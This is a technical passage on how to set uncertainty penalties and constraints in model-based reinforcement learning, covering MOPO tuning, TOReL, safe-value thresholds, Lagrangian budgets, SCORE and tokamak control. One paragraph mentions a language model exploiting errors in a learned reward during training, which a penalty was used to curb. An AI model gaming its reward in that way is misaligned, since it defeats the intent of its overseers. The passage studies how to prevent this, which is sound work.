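The average score rose from 34.2 to 65.2, and the best λ ranged from 0.21 to 39.08. (The paper's stated search range of 1 to 100 for λ cannot be right, because three of the chosen values are below 1.) Some of this spread comes from a difference in units, since a variance is the square of a standard deviation. But even among the six datasets that used the ensemble standard deviation, the best λ ranged from 0.99 to 37.28. Only three of the twelve values lie between 1 and 5.

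The horizon changed at least as much. *MOPO* used rollouts of at most five steps, while half of the tuned settings used 37 or more. Lu and colleagues conclude that longer rollouts with larger penalties usually help. Longer rollouts give the policy more experience of its own behaviour, and the penalty deals with the occasional spikes in error. The table supports longer rollouts better than larger penalties, since two of the settings with 37-step rollouts have a λ of about 1.

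These gains do not isolate the effect of λ. On hopper medium-expert, the score rose from 24.9 to 105.8, but the search increased λ, the horizon and the number of networks together while keeping the original type of estimate. On walker2d medium, part of the apparent gain comes from a weak baseline, which scored −0.1 in the new implementation but 17.8 in the original paper.

Tuning also has limits on other kinds of task. On six datasets in which a robot hand handles a pen or a hammer, tuning raised the average score from about 6 to 20, but conservative Q-learning, which uses no simulator, averaged 46. Lu and colleagues suspect that their learned models do not capture these tasks' sparse rewards accurately.

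### Where the tuning scores come from

Tuning λ requires a score for each trial. The appendix to the paper by Lu and colleagues describes the search but does not state which score it maximised. The paper's conclusion mentions future methods that could assess a policy "without querying the environment", so the score was probably the true return in the physics engine, which a real offline user would not have.

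The problem is common. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, report that many papers tune their settings with trials in the target system and do not count them. They propose a protocol that does:

1. Train 20 policies, each with settings drawn at random from a range that stays the same for every dataset.
2. Pick eight of the policies at random, and let a selection algorithm try them in the target system, one episode at a time.
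3. After each episode, record the true average return of the policy that the algorithm currently considers best.
4. Repeat the selection many times and average the results.

The resulting curve shows how well a method performs after one real trial, after ten, and so on. On tasks other than walking and running, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO never ranked above sixth out of ten methods and did worse than plain imitation at every number of trials. Jackson and colleagues attribute this partly to settings that earlier work had fitted too closely to the walking and running tasks.

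A few real trials can also mislead. On hopper medium, Jackson and colleagues found policies with a mediocre average return but a higher best episode than policies that were consistently better. As the selection algorithm tried more policies once each, it became more likely to see one of these lucky episodes and prefer the wrong policy. This is the optimizer's curse again, this time in the choice between finished policies. (The policies came from a method without a simulator, but nothing in the argument depends on that.)

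Randomness in training also makes λ hard to choose. In the implementation by Jackson and colleagues, five runs of MOPO with the same settings on hopper medium-expert averaged 25.2 with a standard deviation of 47.2. With this much variation, one run at each λ is weak evidence of which λ is better. Lu and colleagues used a single run per trial in their search, though they retrained the final settings four times. The search took about 200 hours on one graphics processor for each dataset, and several runs per trial would have taken much longer.

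### Holding the average penalty at a target

Lu and colleagues also tested a way to avoid choosing λ for each dataset. The user chooses a target Λ for the average penalty, and the algorithm adjusts λ during training:

1. Start with λ = 1.
2. In each round of training, compute the average of λu over a batch of transitions.
3. Raise λ if this average is below Λ, and lower λ if it is above.
4. Continue training the policy with the new λ.

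If the uncertainty u averages 0.25 and the target average penalty Λ is 1, the weight λ settles at 4. If another ensemble's uncertainties are all ten times larger, λ settles at 0.4 and the penalties stay the same. λ adjusts to the scale of u, so the user only has to choose how much reward the policy should lose in an average step. This choice still depends on the task, because a loss of 1 per step is severe for a robot that receives a reward of 2 per step but mild for one that receives 20.

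(The paper has the algorithm minimise the average of log λ · (Λ − λu). If we treat the bracket as fixed, this raises λ when the penalty is already above the target, which is the reverse of step 3. λ would then run away from the target unless the policy reduced its uncertainty by a larger factor than λ grew. Lu and colleagues report that λ settled within about 50 rounds and then stayed stable, so the sign is probably a misprint.)

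With Λ = 1 and 20-step rollouts on every dataset, the average score was 49.0, compared with 34.2 for the settings from *MOPO*. This was almost half of the gain from the full search, without any tuning per dataset. Lu and colleagues also tried Λ = 0.5 with 10-step rollouts, and taking the better of the two results on each dataset raised the average to 57.8. Choosing the better result requires real trials again, but only two per dataset. Automatic tuning may account for only part of the improvement, because these experiments also used longer rollouts, ten networks and the ensemble standard deviation.

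The procedure can lower λ just when the policy is exploiting the simulator. Take the three routes with C's uncertainty at 0.5, and suppose that λ responds only to the total penalty on the route the robot currently takes. At λ = 1 the robot takes B and incurs a penalty of 2. What happens next depends on the target:

- With a target of 1, λ falls to 0.5. B becomes more attractive, and the robot stays on it.
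- With a target of 3, λ rises. At 1.33 the robot switches to C, where λ climbs to 6 and stops.
- With a target of 4, λ rises past 6.67, and the robot ends up on A.

Only targets between 2.67 and 3.33 lead to C, whereas any fixed λ between 1.33 and 6.67 does. The example exaggerates the effect, because a batch's average uncertainty depends less on the policy when the batch also contains recorded transitions. But it does show that the policy can be more sensitive to an automatic rule's target than to a fixed λ.

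### Weights that adapt in other ways

Some recent methods vary the weight between states. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) measures uncertainty U by the distance from a state–action pair to its neighbours in the data, and sets

λ = λ_base · (2 − 1.5/(1 + U))

The weight is half of λ_base when U is 0, 1.25 times λ_base when U is 1, and close to twice λ_base when U is very large. The formula therefore penalizes mild departures from the data relatively lightly and large ones more than proportionally. The user still has to choose λ_base. The formula also cannot correct a poor estimate of U, since a larger U always gives a larger penalty. If each of the three routes had its original uncertainty at a single step, the formula would turn 0.2, 2 and 1.5 into about 0.15, 3.0 and 2.1, and C would still never win.

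Other methods vary the weight during training. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps a list of candidate weights, draws one for each batch, and adjusts the probabilities so that better-performing weights are drawn more often. In its experiments, policies trained with a fixed λ tended to ignore costs when λ was too small and sacrifice reward when it was too large, while the adaptive version balanced the two better. But this λ multiplies a safety cost, which the data record. Simulator error is harder to penalize because the data do not record it for transitions that nobody has tried.

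*DeFlow* (2026) compared a self-adjusting weight with five fixed ones. Its penalty limits how far the policy departs from recorded behaviour and does not measure simulator error, but the results show how much the best weight can change within one task. In a puzzle task, the method trained first offline and then with access to the real system.

| Nominal weight | Offline score | Online score |
|---|---|---|
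| 0.03 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 35 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 23 | 100 |

The fixed weight that worked best in the offline phase failed completely in the online phase. Only the adaptive weight did reasonably well in both, although a fixed weight of 3 beat it offline. According to the paper, its code applied each fixed weight twice, so a nominal 3 was really 9 and a nominal 0.03 was really 0.0009. This put the fixed weights much further apart than intended, and a value between them might have done better.

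### Choosing λ without real trials

A user who cannot test policies on the real system can compare them with *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates the return of one policy from data collected with another. The user trains a policy for each candidate λ, estimates each policy's return on the real system from the recorded data, and keeps the policy with the highest estimate. A common method, fitted Q-evaluation, trains a value network for a fixed policy on the recorded transitions and uses it to estimate that policy's return.

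Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such methods also have settings, which users typically calibrate with real trials. The estimates can also be far off. On halfcheetah, fitted Q-evaluation missed the true return by 470 on average, while an estimate from a calibrated ensemble missed it by 120. On hopper, the errors were 550 and 70, respectively. Fellows and colleagues collected broad data for this test, and narrower data would probably make both estimates worse.

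TOReL, a procedure for choosing settings, first selects an ensemble for which the squared error of the average prediction on the recorded data and the variance between the networks are both small and about equal. An error much larger than the variance means that the networks make similar but wrong predictions. The user then trains a policy for each candidate setting, runs it in the different networks, and keeps the setting whose policy has the highest median return.

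This choice can bring back model exploitation. A policy trained with λ = 0 has the highest simulated return almost by definition, so a user who ranks weights by simulated return would tend to choose the smallest weight. The median protects against this only if most of the networks predict the failure. If three out of five networks wrongly predict a return of 10 for route B, its median is 10 and it ranks above route C. The calibration step makes such shared errors less likely, but it can check the networks only where there are data.

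TOReL nevertheless worked fairly often. Fellows and colleagues tested it with four algorithms, including MOPO and MOReL, and found a strong correlation (above 0.5) between predicted and true returns on 18 of 28 tuning tasks. On the ten tasks where they could compare it with off-policy evaluation, TOReL achieved a strong correlation on six, fitted Q-evaluation on four, and three other methods on at most one. With ReBRAC, which has no simulator penalty, an algorithm that tuned with real trials needed 5,000 to 36,000 real steps to match TOReL on four datasets and did not match it on a fifth. TOReL can therefore save many real steps, but its predicted returns were not reliable on ten of the 28 tasks.

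An engineer could check the size of the penalty more directly by replaying the actions from held-out trajectories in the simulator, from the same starting states, and comparing the simulated returns with the recorded ones. Suppose the simulator overestimates the returns of three trajectories by 1, 2 and 3, and their summed uncertainties are 2, 2 and 1. The weights needed to cancel the overestimates are 0.5, 1 and 3, so λ = 3 would cover all of them. This gives a sensible scale for λ on behaviour like that in the data, but it may not suit other behaviour. With recordings of only A and C, for example, the check would suggest λ = 0.

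Engineers can also try a range of λ values and watch how the policy behaves in the simulator. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) did this for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. When λ was 0.5 or below, the policy earned high simulated rewards by exploiting the simulator's errors. When λ was 2 or above, it kept to regions of low uncertainty and became too conservative. At λ = 1, the simulated reward rose steadily while the uncertainty stayed under control.

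The useful range of weights depends on the system. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) used an uncertainty penalty to keep a language model from exploiting errors in a learned reward during training, and found the same pattern at much larger weights. A weight of 0 gave roughly the same results as an ordinary reward model, 10 worked well, and at 50 the model failed to learn a stable strategy.

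Simulated reward and average uncertainty can both be measured without the real robot. If they rise together, the policy may be exploiting simulator errors, and λ is probably too small. If the robot barely moves and earns little more than it would by standing still, λ is probably too large. Inactivity is easier to interpret, because uncertainty also rises when a policy discovers a good behaviour outside the data. Neither sign detects errors that u misses, and trying different values of λ won't find a good policy that no λ selects. For example, with the original uncertainties for the three routes, an engineer would see the robot switch from B to A at λ = 2.22 and would have no reason to suspect that C was better than both.

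## Penalties against hard constraints for marked regions

Sometimes engineers already know where the simulator is unreliable. For example, if a physics engine treats all ground as firm, its predictions are suspect whenever the robot stands in mud, and the engineers can mark those states in advance. The estimate u(s,a) is then 1 in the marked region and 0 elsewhere, so the engineers only have to choose the size of the penalty. Most of the theory comes from work on safety, where the marked states are falls or collisions, but the same math applies here.

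### How large a fixed penalty must be

The penalty has to deter the policy from mistakes that make entering the region unavoidable, as well as from the region itself. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the example of a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is going too fast to stop. Let H be the largest possible number of steps between the last choice that could have avoided the region and entry into it. Suppose the system never leaves the region once it enters and gets a reward of −C at every step there, while all other rewards lie between r_min and r_max.

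After the wrong choice, the policy can at best collect r_max for H steps and then −C for ever, a return of

[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1−γ)

After the right choice, it can stay out of the region for ever, and its return is at least r_min/(1−γ). Avoidance is therefore optimal if the second quantity exceeds the first, which gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

A cost of C per step for ever adds up to C/(1−γ), so a training algorithm can instead end the rollout on entry and subtract that amount once, much as MOReL does with its halting state. With rewards between 0 and 1, the thresholds are:

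| H | C per step, γ = 0.99 | Single charge, γ = 0.99 | Single charge, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.106 | 10.6 | 18.7 |
| 30 | 0.352 | 35.2 | 226 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 | 376,000 |

At H = 100 and γ = 0.99, the wrong choice can earn a reward of 1 per step for 100 steps, which is worth 63.4 after discounting. The penalty of 173 comes 100 steps later and is also discounted to 63.4, so the two cancel. With γ = 0.9, a penalty 100 steps away has almost no weight, so only an enormous one can influence the choice.

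(Thomas and colleagues count H from the first state in which entry is unavoidable. That state comes one step after the wrong choice, so their formula should strictly contain H + 1. For their H = 10, this raises the threshold on C from 0.106 to 0.117.)

The threshold covers the worst case, in which the safe alternative earns the minimum reward forever. If the robot could always earn at least 0.5 per step outside the region, the single penalty required at H = 100 would fall from 173 to 37. The threshold is too low for mud if the rollout continues after a single penalty, because the robot can walk out and may collect r_max forever on the far side. The penalty must then exceed (r_max − r_min)/((1−γ)γᴴ), which for γ = 0.99 is 111 at H = 10 and 273 at H = 100. Ending the rollout therefore lowers the required penalty by 100, the most that the policy could have earned afterwards.

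All of this assumes that the next state after each action is known. Thomas and colleagues extend the result to a simulator that predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one. They value each action by the worst state in the set. If some action has a value of at least r_min/(1−γ), the action with the highest value is safe. Far from the data, the set may have to be so large that no action reaches this threshold.

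Their practical algorithm learns an ensemble of networks while the robot collects data, and calculates C from the rewards seen so far. Taking the worst prediction across the networks had made exploration too cautious, so the algorithm averages over them instead, which means the guarantee no longer applies. They tested it on four simulated robots, with five training runs each. A violation meant a fall or, for the cheetah, touching the ground with its head. The algorithm matched or beat the returns of several safety methods with a fraction of the violations. Those methods used no simulator, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. However, the same algorithm with C = 0 also had more violations.

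### Safe value functions

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim et al., 2021) proves a more general result for deterministic systems. A state is *viable* if some course of action from it avoids failure forever, and the result assumes that a system that leaves the viable states fails within a fixed time. Above some finite penalty p*, optimal policies of the penalised problem never fail from a viable state and earn as much reward as any policy that never fails. Raising the penalty further does not change the optimal policies, because a policy that never fails never incurs it.

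Their p* also grows exponentially with the time to failure. In one of their examples, a robot on a shelf gets a reward of −1 per unit of time, except at the far end, where it gets 0. If it drives off the edge, it gets +1 per unit of time until it hits the floor and breaks. Discounting cuts a reward's value by 63% per unit of time. With their shelf length and speed, the formula gives a p* of 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time and 39 if it takes three. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalising the earlier of two states when one leads to the other, which here means the edge of the shelf instead of the floor.

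The task reward also affects p*. In a second example, a satellite must hold a given height without crashing or drifting out of radio range. If it gets a reward of 1 for resting at the target height and 0 otherwise, any penalty above zero is enough. If it gets the reward for being near that height at any speed, the penalty has to be 111, because the satellite can collect reward when it is already moving too fast to recover. A reward that subtracts points for speed and thrust needs a penalty of 136, because staying viable can then lose the satellite more points than failing. Engineers can lower p* by removing rewards that a system can still collect when it can no longer avoid failure.

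The theorem concerns exact optimal policies. A neural network that learns a lower value for a marked state may also lower the values of nearby safe states. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty is enough in that case.

### When outcomes are random

In a random system, every action may carry some risk. Thomas and colleagues outline an extension for this case, but it gives no usable threshold. They call an action safe if the best policy can keep its probability of failure below p, and assume that every other action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula works only if qγᴴ exceeds p, but their definitions imply that q is at most p. The difficulty is that a "safe" and an "unsafe" action may differ very little in risk, so a penalty has to be huge to outweigh even a small difference in reward.

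Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, put this difference in risk into the formula. They study tasks without discounting that always end, either in a goal or in an unsafe state. Their penalty depends on two properties of the system. The *diameter* D is the largest expected number of steps before the task ends, over all starting states and all policies that do end it. The *controllability*, here K, is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of a safe ending. (Their definition doesn't exclude pairs of equally safe policies, for which the difference is zero, but it makes sense only if one leaves them out.) The policy with the highest return also has the lowest probability of an unsafe ending if the penalty exceeds

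(r_max − r_min) · D / K

and also leaves the unsafe ending with a lower reward than any ordinary step. The riskier of two policies can gain at most (r_max − r_min)·D along the way, and it raises the probability of the penalty by at least K. With rewards between −1 and 0 and a diameter of 20 steps, the penalty must exceed 20 if K is 1, and 200 if K is 0.1.

Their smallest example shows that the best policy can enter an unsafe state if the penalty is too low. Every step costs 1, the goal is two steps away and the unsafe state is one step away. With a penalty of 1, the best policy enters the unsafe state, because that ends the task for a total cost of 1 instead of 2. With any penalty above 2, the best policy goes to the goal.

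The penalty formula from Nangue Tasse and colleagues is best read as a worst case over all possible rewards. They also claim that with any smaller penalty, the best policy is unsafe whatever the task's rewards are. That is too strong, because no penalty is needed if the safest route also earns the most.

Calculating D and K would require knowing how every policy behaves. The practical algorithm therefore sets the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest values that the value network has predicted so far, and updates it during training. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested this algorithm on a simulated robot that must reach a goal among hazards, with ten training runs per method. The algorithm failed far less often than two algorithms with a collision budget of zero, although its return was lower. The constrained algorithms learned short, risky trajectories that earned more reward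 before a collision ended the episode.

### The price of an excessive penalty

A very large penalty makes training harder, although in theory no penalty is too large in a deterministic system. Suppose ordinary returns lie between 0 and 100 and the penalty for entering the region is 10,000. If the value network's estimate of the probability of entry is off by one percentage point, its estimate of the return is off by 100, which is the whole range of ordinary returns. An error that large hides the differences between good and bad routes. Massiani and colleagues mention numerical problems like this and poor exploration as reasons to prefer the smallest sufficient penalty.

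A large penalty discourages exploration because a policy makes mistakes while it is learning. If an early policy enters the marked region on 1% of its attempts at a task, a penalty of 10,000 reduces its average return by 100 per attempt, so even a perfect task reward would only cancel the loss. Standing still gives a return of 0, which is at least as good. The policy may therefore never practise the task enough to become accurate, even though an accurate policy could do it without incurring the penalty.

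Experiments show a milder form of this. When Thomas and colleagues fixed C by hand, larger values substantially reduced violations but slowed learning of the task. Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the penalty from 0 to 5 in a small grid with a lava square, where a quarter of the moves were random. Small penalties produced unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning.

Inactivity can also be the optimal policy for the task as specified. If each step a walking robot takes carries a small risk of a fall, a large enough penalty for falling makes standing still optimal. The tasks in *ROSARL* rule this out because they penalize delay and must eventually end, but an ordinary walking task has neither property.

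### Budgets and Lagrangians

A constraint states the limit directly. Let c(s,a) be 1 in the marked region and 0 elsewhere, and let J(π) be the expected discounted sum of c along a trajectory of policy π. The *constrained problem* is to

maximise η(π) subject to J(π) ≤ b

where the budget b is the largest expected cost that the engineers will accept. The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn it into a penalised one, using the *Lagrangian*

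L(π,λ) = η(π) − λ(J(π) − b)

For a fixed λ, the term λb is the same for every policy, so maximising L is the same as training on the penalised reward r − λc.

Let g(λ) be the highest value of L over all policies. For any λ of zero or more, g(λ) is at least the best return within the budget, because the second term doesn't lower L for a policy that meets the budget. The *dual problem* is to find the λ that minimizes this upper bound. If the lowest bound equals the best return within the budget, the *duality gap* is zero.

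Routes B and C from the earlier example have simulated returns of 10 and 8. Suppose that B now crosses four steps of mud and C crosses none, that the budget is one step of mud per trip on average, and that there is no discounting.

| λ | Best route after the penalty | Steps in mud | g(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | 4 | 10 |
| 0.25 | B | 4 | 9.25 |
| 0.5 | B and C tie | 0 to 4 | 8.5 |
| 1 | C | 0 | 9 |
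| 2 | C | 0 | 10 |

The best policy within the budget chooses routes at random, taking B on a quarter of its trips and C on the rest, for an average return of 8.5. This equals the lowest value of g(λ), so the gap is zero. If the robot had to take the same route on every trip, the best return within the budget would be 8, leaving a gap of 0.5.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain et al., 2019) proves that the duality gap is zero for a general class of policies and approximately zero for sufficiently flexible networks. A fixed penalty and a budget then describe the same set of trade-offs between return and cost. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that a constrained problem is no harder than an ordinary one, except for the "relatively simple task" of finding the right penalty weight λ.

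But the right λ depends on the solution. It is the extra return from one more unit of budget, which in the example is (10 − 8)/4 = 0.5. To calculate it in advance, an engineer would need to know the returns and costs of the best policies on either side of the budget. Algorithms therefore adjust λ during training, raising it while the cost is over budget and lowering it otherwise.

Even the right λ may not select the right policy. At λ = 0.5, taking B every time, C every time or any mixture of the two gives a penalised return of 8, but only one mixture uses exactly the budget. The robot always takes B if λ is slightly lower and always takes C if λ is slightly higher. Massiani and colleagues construct a similar case in which the budget allows a risky action 10% of the time. With the matching penalty of 10, every probability of taking that action, from 0 to 100%, scores the same. An algorithm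 that adjusts λ may switch between the two extremes and meet the budget only on average over training, while its final policy does not meet it.

This problem does not arise when the budget is zero, because any λ above 0.5 then gives the right policy, route C. The results on fixed penalties have the same kind of threshold. A penalty therefore substitutes well for an absolute ban but poorly for a limited allowance.

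Allowing some visits to a marked region is questionable anyway when the simulator is unreliable there. Route B has a true return of only 2, so the policy that takes it on a quarter of its trips earns 6.5 on average, less than the 8 from always taking C. The budget limits how often the policy exploits the simulator's error, but the policy uses the whole budget.

### What a penalty cannot promise

As with the loose stone, a high enough reward still outweighs the penalty for a violation when λ is fixed. At λ = 1, the robot takes B again if another error in the engine raises B's simulated return above 12. A budget of zero excludes B no matter how high its simulated return is.

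The threshold for C covers every reward up to r_max, so it solves this only if r_max is the highest reward that the simulator can produce. A glitch may push that maximum far above anything seen on the real robot. An engineer can restore the bound by clipping simulated rewards at r_max.

A constraint on the expected number of steps in a marked region still allows trajectories with many such steps if they are rare enough. For example, a limit of one step in mud per trip on average allows four steps on every fourth trip and none on the others. Constraints and penalties also both rely on the simulator to predict when the robot enters the region, so both fail if the simulator predicts that the robot will pass beside the mud but the real robot slides in.

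### Restricting the policy to demonstrated actions

Engineers can also restrict the policy's actions, which requires neither a marked region nor a penalty weight. In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) train a base policy to imitate demonstrations on a real robot. They then improve it in a physics engine, but allow only actions within the base policy's *support*, the set of actions it could have produced in the same situation.

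Their method, SCORE, builds the restriction into the policy:

1. Train a network on the demonstrations to turn random noise and the current observation into an action. Different noise gives different plausible actions.
2. Freeze this network.
3. In the physics engine, train a second network to choose the noise, with a reward that depends almost entirely on whether the task succeeds.
4. Use both networks together on the real robot.

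The frozen network produces the action, whatever noise the second network selects. Training the second network can therefore make a rare but effective action the usual one, but it cannot add actions that the frozen network is unable to produce.

An example with five states shows the purpose of the restriction. In the simulator, the shortest path to the goal passes through a trap, a state from which the real robot cannot recover. Unrestricted training finds this path, and the policy gets stuck in reality. The base policy reaches the goal another way. A small penalty on the trap would also work, because a shortcut that saved one step towards a single reward of 1 would raise the return by only about 1% at γ = 0.99. But someone would have to know about the trap and mark it. The support constraint excludes the trap without marking because the base policy, which works on the real robot, does not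 go there.

A second example compares the support constraint with a limit on the average distance from the base policy. The base policy draws its action from a standard normal distribution, and only actions above some value a* earn a reward. If the limit is smaller than a*, no permitted policy can choose a rewarded action every time. The support constraint permits such a policy because a normal distribution gives every action some probability. For the same reason, it excludes no actions in this example. It would let the policy always choose an action of 6, which the base policy exceeds about once in a billion draws. In practice, the constraint only restricts the policy to the range of actions that the frozen network produces.

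Yu, Huey and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, the best policy in simulation among those within the support is also the best of them in reality. The real robot must be able to carry out every policy within the support, and the simulator must rank these policies in the right order. The second assumption is strong, because the simulator's errors in estimating returns must never change which of two demonstrated behaviours looks better.

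The SCORE experiments used eight tasks for a robot arm with a four-fingered hand, such as pinching a cube, screwing in a light bulb and picking up a credit card. Each task had 90 to 170 demonstrations, and each method had 8 to 24 real-world trials per task. The table gives average success rates across the tasks.

| Method | In simulation | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1.8% | 37.8% |
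| Unrestricted training | 61.8% | 17.8% |
| Penalty for departing from demonstrations | 62.4% | 26.9% |
| Small corrections to the base policy's actions | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| SCORE, support only | 76.1% | 79.2% |
| SCORE, support plus small corrections | 76.2% | 89.9% |

(The simulated tests were harder because they varied the objects and their physical properties more widely, which is why some methods did better in reality.)

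Unrestricted training made the real robot perform worse than before. In a task of pushing a ball into a goal, the resulting policy succeeded in 91% of simulated trials and 20% of real ones. It had learned to strike the table hard and trap the ball, which worked only with the simulator's model of contact. SCORE succeeded in 50% of simulated trials and 60% of real ones.

The penalty in the table multiplies the distance from demonstrated actions by a weight, and its results depended heavily on that weight. On the cube task, a weight of 100 led to a dangerous strategy, and a weight of 100,000 preserved the base policy's mistakes. A weight of 10,000 was the best of the five tested, with 60% success on the real robot, compared with 30% for the base policy and 100% for SCORE.

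No method in the comparison penalised simulator uncertainty, so it does not test the penalties described in the earlier sections. The penalised method also used a different kind of network and an extra training stage, so its low score may not come from the penalty alone. The comparison with small corrections is cleaner, since that method is SCORE without the choice of noise. Adding that choice raised real success from 59.5% to 89.9%.

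The best version of SCORE adds a small correction to the frozen network's action, which lets the policy step slightly outside the support, so it is not a strict constraint either. The correction made no difference to the average in simulation but added about 11 percentage points on the real robot.

The restriction makes SCORE depend on how varied the demonstrations are. On the cube task, it succeeded 40% of the time when all demonstrations were successful first attempts and 100% when some included a failure and a second try, although the two base policies were about equally good. A base policy trained to grasp a bottle could learn to pick up a carrot, with 67% success, because it sometimes pinched the bottle's neck, while one trained to grasp a cup could not because it had never learned to pinch. An uncertainty penalty would have let the policy try actions missing from the demonstrations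 where the simulator seemed reliable.

### When to use which

A constraint has the advantage of meaningful units. An engineer can decide that a robot may spend at most 1% of its time in mud without knowing anything about the reward. If someone doubles all the rewards, the 1% limit can stay the same, while a penalty weight would have to double to have the same effect.

The disadvantage of a hard constraint is that sometimes no policy can satisfy it. If the robot starts two steps inside the mud and the budget is zero, the constrained problem has no solution. An algorithm that raises λ whenever the cost is over budget would then keep raising it without limit, until the reward no longer affected the policy. A constraint that only forbids entering the region on the next step can also become impossible to satisfy partway through a task. A car that is going too fast satisfies this rule until every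 available action would take it into the region.

A penalised problem always has a solution. If the penalty is 1 per step in mud, the robot that starts there incurs the smallest penalty by taking the shortest way out. Control engineers use *soft constraints* for the same purpose. *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Constrained Piecewise Affine Systems* (2023) deals with systems that follow different linear equations in different regions. It replaces the limits on the state with a penalty proportional to the violation, and gives finite values to states where the original value function is undefined. The controller can then compare two states that violate the limits and choose the one closer to the permitted region.

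Penalties and constraints can also be combined, as in SPiDR, which places an uncertainty penalty inside a constraint. For a region that engineers have marked because the simulator is wrong there, the choice depends on whether the robot can always stay out. If it can, a hard constraint is simpler, because there is no reason to weigh simulated rewards from inside the region against a penalty. If the robot sometimes has to cross the region, a penalty for each step inside keeps the crossing short.

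## Penalties in physics simulators

The mud in the previous section was easy to mark because the engineers knew that the physics engine modeled all ground as firm. A physics engine has no built-in measure of when its predictions are poor. It computes one next state from one set of equations, so there is no ensemble whose disagreement could serve as u(s,a). Engineers have to get this information from people who know the engine's flaws, from recordings of the real machine, or from running the engine several times with different physical parameters.

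### Flaws that the engineers know about

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped vessel for nuclear fusion research that uses magnetic fields to hold a hot plasma in place. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained policies in a simulator and then ran them without further adjustment on TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland. Each policy set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

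The simulator solves equations for the currents in the coils, the vessel and the plasma, and for the balance of forces that shapes the plasma. It does not model how heat and current spread inside the plasma. Degrave and colleagues randomly varied uncertain quantities, such as the plasma's resistance and pressure, between episodes, within ranges identified from experiments. Where they knew that the simulator represented the dynamics poorly, they instead used rewards that discourage the policy from entering those regimes, and conditions that end the episode with a large negative reward. They call this "learned-region avoidance".

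Ending the episode works much like the halting rule in MOReL, except that people define the unknown region. Similar conditions also enforce operating limits, such as the maximum coil current, so the policy learns to avoid dangerous regimes and badly simulated ones in the same way.

The discount factor determines how far ahead such a termination can influence the policy. Degrave and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and scaled the rewards so that a second of perfect performance earns 100, or 0.01 per step. By the formula for marked regions in the previous section, a single penalty of 1.73 is enough if the last chance to avoid the regime comes 100 steps, or 10 milliseconds, before entry. If it comes 100 milliseconds before entry, the penalty has to be about 23,000. Terminations therefore suit failures that develop quickly. The fastest instability the policies had to control grew by a factor of 2.7 in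 less than a millisecond.

One known flaw in the simulator was its model of the power supplies. A real supply can get stuck and deliver no current for some time if the policy requests too low a voltage when the current in a coil changes direction. The simulated supplies never got stuck because they had only a delay and an offset. Degrave and colleagues added a reward component that penalized currents near zero. The resulting policy raised the voltage when it reversed a current, so the current passed through that range quickly. A complete ban on currents near zero would have failed, because a current must pass through zero to change direction.

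Degrave and colleagues score each objective between 0 and 1 and combine the scores, for example with a weighted geometric mean, so the component is not subtracted from the reward as in r − λu. Suppose a policy scores 0.9 for the plasma's shape and 0.01 for its coil currents. With equal weights, the geometric mean is 0.095, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.455. A single bad score can therefore remove nearly all of a step's reward, but it cannot make the reward negative.

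The policies worked well on the real machine. In a basic test, the typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the plasma current and 0.75 cm in the plasma's outline, well within the targets of 5 kiloamperes and 2 cm. Other policies produced several unusual plasma shapes, and one kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds. These results support the training procedure as a whole, including the sensor model and the varied parameters, but do not show how much the penalties contributed. Degrave and colleagues warn that their policies are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions, in which the plasma is suddenly lost, and advise a separate protection system for machines that cannot tolerate disruptions.

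Later fusion work also leaves the question open. *Reinforcement Learning Based Plasma Shape Control via Isoflux scheme on superconductor tokamak* describes a policy that ran on EAST, a tokamak in China, and credits careful reward design with narrowing the gap between simulation and machine. *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (2025) combines simple physics with a model learned from 311 plasma experiments, only five of them in the high-performance regime that matters for reactors. The researchers trained across many versions of this model to find ways of shutting the plasma down that avoid several instability limits with high probability. On the real machine, the plasma had significantly less current and energy left when it ended. That result supports training across uncertain models more than penalties for known flaws.

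Experts can only penalise flaws that someone has noticed, and their list of flaws can go out of date. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that parts wear and temperatures change, which alters stiffness, backlash and vibration in ways that simulators rarely capture. A region that the simulator modelled well when the robot was new may need a penalty a year later.

### Correcting the reward with real transitions

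If some data from the real machine are available, a program can look for the flaws itself. Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, add a correction to the reward for each simulated transition:

Δr = log p_real(s′|s,a) − log p_sim(s′|s,a)

If a transition is equally likely in the simulator and the real system, the correction is zero. If its probability is 50% in the simulator and 5% in the real system, the correction is log(0.05/0.5), a deduction of about 2.3.

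The formula comes from treating control as a problem of matching two distributions over trajectories. In the target distribution, trajectories obey the real dynamics and are weighted by the exponential of their total reward. The policy produces the other distribution in the simulator. Eysenbach and colleagues choose the policy that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target. The logarithm of the ratio between a trajectory's two probabilities is a sum over steps, and each step contributes the reward, a term that favours random actions, and Δr.

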